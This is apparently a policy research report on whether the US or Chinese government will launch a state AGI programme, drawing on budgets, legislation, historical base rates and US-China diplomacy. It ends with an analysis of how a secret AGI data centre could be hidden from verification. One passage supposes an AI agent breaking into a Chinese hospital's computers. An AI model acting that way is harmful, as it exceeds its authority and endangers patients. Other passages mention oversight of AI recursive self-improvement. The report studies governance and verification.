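European governments have also treated advanced AI mainly as something to test and regulate. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023 to examine companies' models. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human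 reasoning in 2026. The Commission did not treat this as an emergency, as a government that took it literally would have.

### Money and law

MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Trump administration's defence request to Congress for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That is more than half of Levin and Maas's yardstick for a crash programme. The Pentagon could use that much computing capacity to train large models, or to run models it had bought on secret data that it did not want in a company's data centre. The request alone does not show which it intends.

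Congress may not provide the money. The administration put the funding in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, and after that no such package can pass without their votes.

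Congress has started to mention AGI in the annual laws that authorise defence policy. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, with AGI among its subjects. In June 2026, Pat Harrigan, a Republican representative from North Carolina, proposed much more for the fiscal 2027 act. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon's AI office to hold war games about AGI, plan for emergencies with AI developers, and define levels of AGI to help intelligence agencies decide what to look for.

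The amendment defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts "across a wide variety of domains", including weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. A system could meet that standard and still be poor at much ordinary mental work, so the Pentagon might declare that AGI had arrived before most researchers did. Harrigan also seems to have had the old worry about generals and their scientists in mind, since every general and admiral would learn about the state and direction of AGI development. At least half of the initiative's technical staff would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and the Pentagon would arrange for staff to spend 90 days or more at leading AI laboratories.

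One clause goes further and would have the Pentagon assess whether to create a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI. The assessment would cover the project's chain of command, location, staff and defences against Chinese spies. This clause comes closer than any of the other official measures to the programme Aschenbrenner predicted. But it only proposes a study, which could conclude that the Pentagon should leave AGI to companies.

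The fiscal 2027 act has no final text yet. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compare the version the full House had passed by mid-October with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* describes negotiators still working on a joint version. By the start of December, lawmakers were also trying to add controls on chip exports.

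The new Congress is more likely to add oversight than to pay for a state AGI programme. In an exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. A new bipartisan caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and to submit to audits of it.

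If Trahan's rules became law, officials might learn that AI had begun to automate its own development while there was still time to respond. The same information could persuade a later government that artificial general intelligence was within reach, and lead it to start a crash programme that the law's sponsors never wanted. So far, though, American officials have mostly renamed AI, asked companies to regulate themselves and set up groups to study the risks.

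## How often governments have led major technologies, and their past AI programmes

Counting other cases is one way to judge whether the Manhattan Project was typical, as Aschenbrenner assumes, or an exception, as Tabarrok argues. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways drew up an unpublished list of important innovations, and a later analyst used it to estimate that the US government had been in control in about 28% of cases.

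### Counting the cases

The list starts with the automobile in 1886, runs to 2023, and covers three kinds of technology that might resemble AGI. Some are general-purpose technologies, which improve greatly after their invention and spread through the whole economy. Some achieved an ambitious goal of a serious scientific field, and others have both military and civilian uses.

The analyst counted a technology as government-controlled if the government made at least half of the main decisions about it just before it first succeeded. The same threshold defines a state AGI programme. The government did not need to own the patents, but regulation of the kind American AI companies face would not be enough.

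Some cases count as fractions. Several groups developed the digital computer under different arrangements, for example, so the analyst scored it as one-third government-controlled.

| Innovations | Number | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| In war or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Costing over $1 billion | 8 | 3 | 38% |
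| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The analyst adjusted costs for the size of the economy, so a project counts as expensive if the same share of GDP would exceed $1 billion today. With only eight expensive projects, one different outcome would have made the rate 25%, almost the same as for cheap ones. The wartime figure is also hard to interpret because it covers the two world wars and the Cold War. In practice, this separates the years from 1914 to about 1991 from those before and after, and those decades differed in many other ways. The effects of cost and war also overlap, since governments often fund expensive research because of a war, so a forecaster cannot simply add them together.

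To get a figure for AGI, the analyst assumed a ten-year cold war between the United States and China, followed by a period in which 70% of years were peaceful. The wartime rate of 35% applies to the first decade, and a weighted average of the wartime and peacetime rates, 23.8%, applies after that. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI a 56% chance of arriving within ten years, so the estimate is 0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × 23.8%, or about 30%. Assuming a peaceful first decade instead gives 20%. Weighting each expensive case three times as heavily as a cheap one, without adjusting for war, gives 31%.

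All these figures assume that someone eventually builds AGI, and they concern only the US government. The remaining 70% or so includes foreign governments and universities as well as companies.

### The aeroplane and the human genome

The analyst scored the aeroplane as zero. One critic objected that Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman had worked for the US government in the Second World War. The analyst replied that the score came from Anderson-Samways, who regarded the inventors as the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation at the time. The critic answered that by this reasoning AI could never count as government-controlled, because the scientists who invented neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s had little government involvement.

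The critic also questioned the label of zero for decoding the human genome, a project that the US government initiated, largely funded and directed. That label is harder to defend than the one for the aeroplane. A fraction might be fairest, since a private company, Celera, produced its own draft of the genome at about the same time.

Changing the aeroplane to a one would raise the overall rate from 28% to about 32%, and changing both would raise it to 35%. Both inventions date from peacetime, so changing these two disputed labels would also raise the peacetime rate from 19% to 36%, slightly above the wartime rate, which would remove the apparent effect of war.

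The analyst accepted that the list mixes early breakthroughs with later stages of development, but defended this because nobody knows which stage will matter most for AGI. That stage could be a scientific discovery, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods. A better study would score government control at each stage and give more weight to the stages that mattered most. This would capture cases like the aeroplane, where the US government had no part in the first flight but directed much of the industry by the time aircraft could decide a war. A government could similarly miss the invention of AGI and still control its most important uses.

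The choice of cases is another weakness. The entries range from one as broad as "nanotechnology" to one as narrow as extending the range of hosts a virus can infect. The list includes the standard model of particle physics but not relativity, and leaves out the gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 fighter.

The count of who was in control also leaves out much of what governments do, such as buying and steering technologies. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) argues that the myth of the lone American entrepreneur has hidden the state's part in building the technology industry, including steady defence funding and a permissive antitrust policy. Neither gives officials control of half the decisions, so neither raises the 28%.

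### What the figure means for AGI in 2026

The historical rate is only a starting point because it leaves out everything particular to AI. Two facts about 2026 seem to make government leadership more likely than that rate. Relations between the United States and China look more like those of the Cold War than those of the 1990s, and frontier AI is very expensive. The hardware for GPT-4 cost an estimated $780 million, and the campus planned in southern Ohio could cost several hundred times as much.

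The fact that governments control more of the expensive technologies should count for less than it appears to. The analyst suggested that this is because few others can pay for them, but companies can now pay for AI. A shift of this kind was visible by 2019, before the present boom, when the five largest American defence contractors together spent less than half as much on research as companies such as Microsoft and Google.

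The analyst found no clear decline in government control since 1886, and only a mild fall in the American share of research spending among seven large economies, from 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020. A steeper fall reported by the Congressional Research Service, from 69% to 31%, seems to rest on a misread diagram. These percentages compare the United States with other countries, and don't measure the US government's share of American research, which matters more here.

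The best reason to lower the estimate is that companies now lead the work. To control the first AGI, the US government would probably have to take over that work, and the count does not show how often it has done so with other technologies. Contractors completed only about 1.7 of the 7.7 innovations that the government controlled, or 6% of the whole list. The partnerships envisioned by Aschenbrenner and by Harris and Harris would belong to this small group. But the analyst classed everyone on the Manhattan Project as a government employee, and a stricter classification would give partnerships a better record.

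The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is evidence in the other direction, because it showed that officials can gain control of a model's release within a day. *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* also predicts that AI companies will face tighter laws and stronger demands to serve national defence. It bases this on a model of how relations between governments, companies and researchers change over the life of a strategic technology, with American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography as its cases. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, though, describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American AI companies. If AGI arrives in the next few years, 30% looks too high for a government that has not yet begun a programme. A later arrival would leave more time for a crisis to prompt one.

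### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments have also tried to build intelligent machines themselves. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Project to build a new kind of computer that would reason from stored knowledge. Its engineers chose the programming language Prolog, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine searches for answers that follow from them. Watkins writes in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* that the software was supposed to work out what a user wanted and then do it.

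The ministry set up a central institute, which built five models of a "parallel inference machine". These divided a problem among many processors, 512 in one model, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

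The machines worked, but few people wanted them. According to a June 1992 *New York Times* report reproduced by Watkins, the computer industry had moved in another direction since 1982. By the time of the report, the ministry was offering the software to anyone who would take it, including foreigners. The project ended in March 1993 after a final year of evaluation because its term was over and the results gave the ministry little reason to extend it on the same scale.

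Experts disagreed about whether the FGCS project had failed. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that its economic impact so far was probably close to zero, which would make it a total failure by an economist's standard. He thought this was the wrong standard for basic research, and praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. But many of the project's admirers worked in the same field. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, compared the evaluation workshop to "psychological warfare" against two ministry officials, as one logic programming researcher after another asked for the institute's life to be extended. *Report on FGCS Project* noted a lack of support from Japanese manufacturers, even though they had supplied staff and worked as subcontractors.

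### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

The Japanese project alarmed the United States. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and in 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme, a ten-year plan to develop machine intelligence. Britain started its own programme, Alvey, at about the same time, according to a summary hosted by the Swiss university EPFL.

DARPA spent about $1 billion, paying universities and companies to work on everything from faster chips to AI software and trying to advance all of these together. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists three applications meant to win over the armed services: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, software to help the Navy manage battles, and robotic vehicles for the Army.

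According to AIWS, the programme met some of its specific targets but missed its overall goals. DARPA lost confidence in the AI work during the late 1980s and shifted more of its effort to high-performance computing. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, date the end of the quest to 1993. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, asks whether small increments of scientific progress are worth billions of dollars to taxpayers. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no financial support, and wonders what DARPA might have achieved by funding network research instead.

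Wang writes that all the early projects to build a machine with human-comparable intelligence failed, whoever paid for them, so the failure of the government projects doesn't show that governments are bad at AI. Japan and the United States spent heavily before anyone knew a method that more money could scale up, which is the mistake Levin and Maas would predict. A government that acted now could start from models that already work. The 1980s programmes are better evidence of why governments pursue AI than of how well they do it. Officials in Washington started theirs largely because they feared that another country would get there first, and that fear returned long before anyone could say whether Japan's approach would succeed.

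### Brain-inspired programmes

Later American programmes were inspired by the brain. DARPA's SyNAPSE, which began in 2008, aimed to build electronics that worked more like nerve cells. IBM received about $53 million and in 2014 produced TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons that used very little power. The chip was an engineering achievement, but the companies that now lead AI train their models on other hardware.

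IARPA's MICrONS programme began in 2016 and cost roughly $100 million over about five years. Its researchers recorded the activity of cells in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and mapped how the cells connected, hoping to find rules that would improve machine learning. Their map, described in full in 2025, contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. It has been far more useful to neuroscientists than to AI developers. Both programmes ran for a fixed term, as DARPA's and IARPA's programmes usually do, and neither agency followed them with an attempt to build AGI.

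The Defense Department also asked JASON, a panel of independent scientists, to study AI and AGI. The panel published its study in January 2017, the Federation of American Scientists reported. It considered AI very important to the department's missions but recommended only modest spending on AGI, which it did not see as a fast-moving field.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. Baum searched the field's journal and conference papers, earlier technical surveys, project websites and the press, and recorded each project's institution, location, size and any military connections. According to GCRI's summary, few projects had military connections, and most of those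 were American university groups with military funding.

In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) widened the search to databases of start-ups and software, and found 72 projects in 37 countries. About half belonged to private corporations. Nine projects had identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research and sometimes for tactical uses. They saw no sign that any part of a government, including the military, was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, and suggested that governments might matter mainly as regulators.

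Two of the four largest projects, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain in Switzerland, were nevertheless publicly funded. The European Union and its partners spent about €600 million on the Human Brain Project over ten years. GCRI classed both as academic, which is reasonable because scientists made most of the decisions, but it means that governments can be funding research even when no projects are classed as government projects.

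Both surveys relied on public information and searched mainly in English, so they could not rule out a secret programme. They also missed projects that were not secret. The second survey concluded that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the first had overlooked more than a third of them. The surveys may have missed a larger share in China, where the 2020 survey found only five projects. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* calls state involvement in Chinese AI "ubiquitous", and a search in English may not show how far it extends.

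The surveys are now out of date. In 2020, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at the top of the list alongside two attempts to simulate a brain, both of which have since ended. Counting projects was also more informative when many small groups seemed to have a chance, whereas a handful of companies now have most of the computing power. Military connections have spread from university laboratories to the leading AI companies. By the surveys' standard, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all gained a military connection when they signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025.

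## How far China's government is pursuing AGI

Analysts draw opposite conclusions from what China's government has published about AI. Some think AGI is already a central aim of state policy. Others think officials mainly want AI used in factories, hospitals and government offices, and that the people trying to build AGI in China work for companies.

### General AI in the Five-Year Plan

On 12 March 2026, China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, the main guide to national policy until 2030. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other technologies. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of specialists, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan.

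Half a sentence of China's 15th Five-Year Plan is about AGI. After encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, the planners promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China.

The Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), in which "general" describes "artificial intelligence". It can mean AGI in the American sense, or simply AI that does more than one kind of job. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined hundreds of Chinese documents for its 2022 study and concluded that the term referred to a search for more broadly capable AI, whether less able than people, equally able or more able. A Chinese official who reports progress on "general AI" could therefore mean a step towards superintelligence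 or a chatbot that can also read X-rays.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, used the term in 2023, and the party's newspaper later explained it by contrasting general AI with AI built for a single task. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, takes this as a sign that the leaders did not mean AGI. But the passage quoted in *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) supports his reading less than he suggests, because the newspaper also equated general AI with "strong AI" that generalises as people do. The newspaper's example was more modest, a system that combines text, pictures and speech and applies past experience to a new task, which some products already on sale arguably do.

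Trivium calls the half-sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. A commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online discussion, points out that the State Council, China's cabinet, had used the same Chinese term in its 2017 AI plan, in a passing reference to mathematical models and theories. The half-sentence is therefore either not the first reference to AGI or not clearly a reference to it.

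Trivium suggests that the planners wrote "explore" because they doubt that making current models larger is the only way forward. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention AGI, and infers that officials see general AI as a goal for later. Her reading is reasonable, since a government in a hurry would want results from this year's budget.

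### The case that AGI is already state policy

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published before the plan, argues that AGI had become an explicit policy goal by 2025. Its best evidence is the institutions the state has set up. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Its founder and director, Song-Chun Zhu, had been a leading computer vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core human mental abilities, a goal close to the American idea of AGI.

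Local governments followed. In 2023 Beijing's city government promised to pool computing power, pay for research on large models and look for new routes to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a national competition that drew more than 300 teams, some of which could win subsidies worth millions. In April 2025 Shanghai started a programme with five branches of general AI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes similar initiatives in Wuhan, where researchers expose AI to real-world problems to try to make it more general.

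CSET's 2022 study described about 30 organisations working on three kinds of research: ordinary machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. It also noted that the 2017 plan aims for a "first mover advantage", which could keep growing if AI helped to build better AI, as Aschenbrenner also expects. CSET's list is a good guide to how much Chinese research could lead to general AI. But it includes the research arms of Baidu and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, so it doesn't reliably show how much of that research the state directs.

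BIGAI is the strongest candidate for a Chinese state AGI programme. It counts as one if officials, rather than Zhu and his colleagues, make at least half of its main decisions. But its approach to AGI differs from the one that has produced the most capable models so far.

The Jamestown Foundation's article is less convincing about the national leadership. President Xi Jinping did not mention AGI when he told the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the advantage in AI, so the article can only treat his speech as a tacit endorsement. It also cites as evidence an industry ministry meeting that called for "general large models" alongside models for particular industries, but officials could have meant only ordinary chatbots.

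Its better argument is that spreading AI and trying to reach AGI support each other. Data centres, training data and paying customers help a company whether it wants to automate a mine or build a superintelligence. Policies that promote AI in mines therefore don't, on their own, rule out that a government also wants AGI.

### The case that the state mainly wants AI in use

The State Council launched AI Plus, China's main policy for AI adoption, in August 2025. Chan compares it to Internet Plus, a 2015 policy that encouraged industries and public services to go online, and notes that AI Plus does not directly mention AGI. DGA Group's *China’s AI Plus Plan Highlights Role of Government* (2025) describes the policy as state support for a process that private companies lead. AI Plus sets adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, treats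 as aspirations.

Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (1 December 2026) reported the state planning commission's claim that AI had reached more than 80% of key industries. The figure means little unless we know how much AI a factory must use to count. The commission's priorities for the next few years are more informative: mining, work at heights and disaster response.

Chan suggests that Chinese officials might care less about AGI than American officials do because they are unsure how fast AI will improve, do not assume that the first country to reach AGI will keep its lead, and see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. Yao Shunyu, whom the technology company Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, has argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once someone has shown that it works. If officials agree with him, they can leave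 American companies to fund the experiments that fail.

Chinese company leaders talk about AGI much more freely. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's destination. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot because he saw the pursuit of AGI as a moonshot, and the head of Zhipu says he and his colleagues started the company to find out what AGI is. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said AGI is a certainty and that self-improving superintelligence will follow.

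The Jamestown Foundation takes Wu's speech as a sign of what the party-state believes, while Chan takes it as a sign of how far companies and officials differ. Chan's reading is more convincing, because American executives make similar speeches, which do not show that Washington is building AGI. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies have more reason to keep their public aims in line with their government's, but this shows only that officials tolerate the goal of building AGI.

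The Five-Year Plan also promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical methods, partners and spending on state-funded projects, according to Ben Murphy, a CSET translator who contributed to the DigiChina forum. A state AGI programme would need officials to make many of those choices. Charles Sun of Yale argues in the same forum that the state steers companies through prices without telling them which models to build. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips.

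### Money, chips and data centres

The Chinese state invests heavily in AI, but the American private sector invests far more. Chinese state-guided funds put an estimated $184 billion or more into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. That averages just under $8 billion a year. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285 billion in 2025 alone, far more than private investment in China. The Chinese government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions of dollars more in 2025, which could narrow the gap. But these sums cover the whole AI industry, and the banks' pledges may be loans that companies must repay.

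Chips are a harder limit on China's AI development. The United States allows China to buy some advanced processors, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence. On 16 November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese companies from using better American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, describes the shortage of computing power as a real constraint, but says Chinese developers have found ways to work around it.

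Beijing has added to the shortage by being cautious about letting in H200s, because it wants to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chan takes this as evidence against a sprint to AGI. It is good evidence of that, but a government that expected AGI in 15 years might well accept fewer chips now to depend less on the United States later.

The state has not gathered the country's computing power in one place either. Local governments built many data centres without enough demand for them, and state companies and agencies often run their own small ones. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that Xi called for a "whole-of-nation" approach in January while warning provinces against reckless spending. Officials are building a national network that sends work to data centres with spare capacity, and they want more organisations to rent computing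 power from large cloud companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips and runs clusters of Chinese chips for more than 400 clients. Chan found no sign in February that the state was taking over such companies' data centres.

The Five-Year Plan raises the possibility of "ultra-large" computing clusters. Such a cluster could train a frontier model, but it could also serve thousands of ordinary businesses.

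### What the army wants from large models

Most of what outsiders know about the People's Liberation Army and large models concerns how the army uses them. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does. In 2024 Reuters found a paper by Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, who had adapted an early version of Llama, a model Meta lets anyone download. Their tool, ChatBIT, answered questions on military subjects and was meant to help with intelligence work.

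An army that adapts a foreign company's old model is acting as a customer for AI rather than a developer of it. No Chinese military project aimed at AGI is publicly known, though the army publishes little about its most sensitive work. The army could also benefit from AGI without such a project. If Alibaba or DeepSeek succeeded in building it, Chinese officers could expect to use it, much as the Pentagon uses American companies' models.

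### How each side's fears feed the other's

Levin and Maas's prisoner's dilemma requires only that each government believes the other might race. Chan writes that officials in Washington feared the balance of power would collapse if China reached AGI first, and that this fear became a main reason for limiting chip exports. The commission that proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI relied on the same fear. Companies also encourage this fear. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *An anon asks the question*, written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, cites OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI has an obvious interest in making this claim because it supports the case for helping OpenAI.

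Chinese officials can likewise point to the United States. When the Five-Year Plan appeared, a Communist Party journal defended the plan's "extraordinary measures" by citing the Genesis Mission and American chip-factory subsidies as examples of what other governments were already doing. The White House likened Genesis to the Manhattan Project, and Chinese readers have no particular reason to discount the comparison.

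Measures that one government considers defensive can look like preparation to the other. American export controls gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and Americans who already believed in the race would see a large Chinese chip programme as proof of it. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model made Beijing more eager to guard its own technology. In July officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) about limits on foreign access. If China closes its best models because it fears Mythos, Americans will know less about them and find it easier to imagine the worst.

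A US president who doubted that China was racing to build AGI might still approve an American AGI project as insurance. Beijing would then have much better evidence of a race than either side has now.

### The dialogue with the United States

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced that talks would be held by November and that they would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry kept the term "artificial intelligence" and said it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

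The channel was still being set up in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments still need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and must agree on which incidents are bad enough to pass on.

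The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

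None of these announcements limits what either country may train. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the two countries' relations allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A working channel could still keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, for instance if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. It would be much less help in determining whether either government was secretly racing to build AGI. Exchanges on testing might help a little if each side learned which abilities the other was testing for.

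### Observations that would separate the two readings

Chan would expect a government racing to AGI to import as many advanced chips as it could, take control of companies' data centres and stop developers from releasing their best models for anyone to download. Since he wrote, the July talks have made the last point less reassuring, although Chinese developers at the Shanghai conference said nobody had pressed them to close their models.

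Even a ban on open releases would be ambiguous evidence that China's government is pursuing AGI. The United States suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5 without taking over its development, and China could restrict models for the same security reasons. If officials also ordered rival companies to share unpublished methods with one another or with a state laboratory, that would be stronger evidence, because sharing methods would help build a better model but would not keep existing models from foreigners.

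Outsiders would find a very large state computing cluster similarly hard to interpret until they learned who was using it. If officials reserved most of it for a single general-purpose model for months while businesses waited, they would be putting AGI ahead of the adoption targets they now advertise. Renting it to hundreds of companies would instead fit AI Plus.

The most direct evidence would show who decides what Chinese developers train. If officials began to approve training runs at DeepSeek or Alibaba, or set targets for what models can do rather than how many factories use them, the Jamestown Foundation's view would look much stronger. If those companies are still choosing their own methods and customers several years from now, even as their models approach human ability, Chan will have been right about the government, though China may still get AGI.

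## Whether an AGI programme could be kept secret

How well a government could hide an AGI programme depends on who is looking, because journalists, legislators and foreign spies have access to different evidence. It also depends on what the government wants to hide. A large data centre is hard to conceal, but it is much easier to build one openly and conceal what runs inside it.

### The traces a programme leaves

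In 1949, British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, though some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts the episode and argues that AI is unlikely to have an equivalent. Training a model releases nothing that drifts across a border, so foreign agencies have to look for the chips, electricity, buildings, money and people it requires.

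Few companies handle the most advanced AI chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of them. TSMC, designers such as Nvidia, and customs officers can all see a large order. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to the companies that own them. They think the owners of many of the others could also be traced, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A secret site with 100,000 chips would need about a tenth of those. A large order could also look innocent, because cloud companies buy chips in bulk and rent them to customers they do not name. Chips that China makes for itself would not appear in TSMC's or Nvidia's records.

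Utilities and grid operators can see how much electricity a site uses. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office block, but so do cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, the largest of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. A state could also avoid the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a navy could power a large hidden site with a type of reactor it already uses.

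Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is hard to hide from above. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company SatVu says its satellites can record heat by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Satellite pictures also help check public lists of data centres, which vary in completeness and accuracy, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes. But a secret data centre can look exactly like a commercial one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it.

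A government could build the data centre under the sea or underground, where analysts might mistake the excavation for a bunker or a mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) argues that power and cooling would be manageable under the sea, but repairs would not. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 chips, was interrupted about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, often because of a loose or dirty connection that someone has to fix by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

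Money is easier to hide. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses prices that work out at about $50,000 for each Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, including servers and networking. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost about $5 billion, or roughly half a percent of the Pentagon's budget request for 2026. Auditors and legislators on the right committees might see the payment, but even they could mistake it for one of the military's many other secret purchases, such as spy satellites.

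People outside intelligence agencies can notice when researchers stop publishing or leave their jobs. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb. A similar silence in AI would be weaker evidence today because the leading companies already keep their advances to themselves. Colleagues and recruiters would still notice if well-known researchers left their jobs without saying where they were going. Retirement or an unannounced start-up could explain one such departure, but 50 in the same month would be harder to explain.

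Although each trace can have an innocent explanation, several at one site would narrow the possibilities. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, which borrows its approach from anti-money-laundering work, suggests linking import records, building permits, grid connection requests, job advertisements, satellite images and water use data. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, would have no reason to hire AI researchers. The method works best in countries that publish such records.

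### How large a secret site would be

xAI's Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, reportedly drew about 300 MW when it held about 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kW a chip. A secret site with 100,000 such chips would therefore draw about 150 MW, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. Teague and colleagues reach the same figure for 100,000 H100s. They start with 70 MW for the chips alone, then add the rest of the servers and the network.

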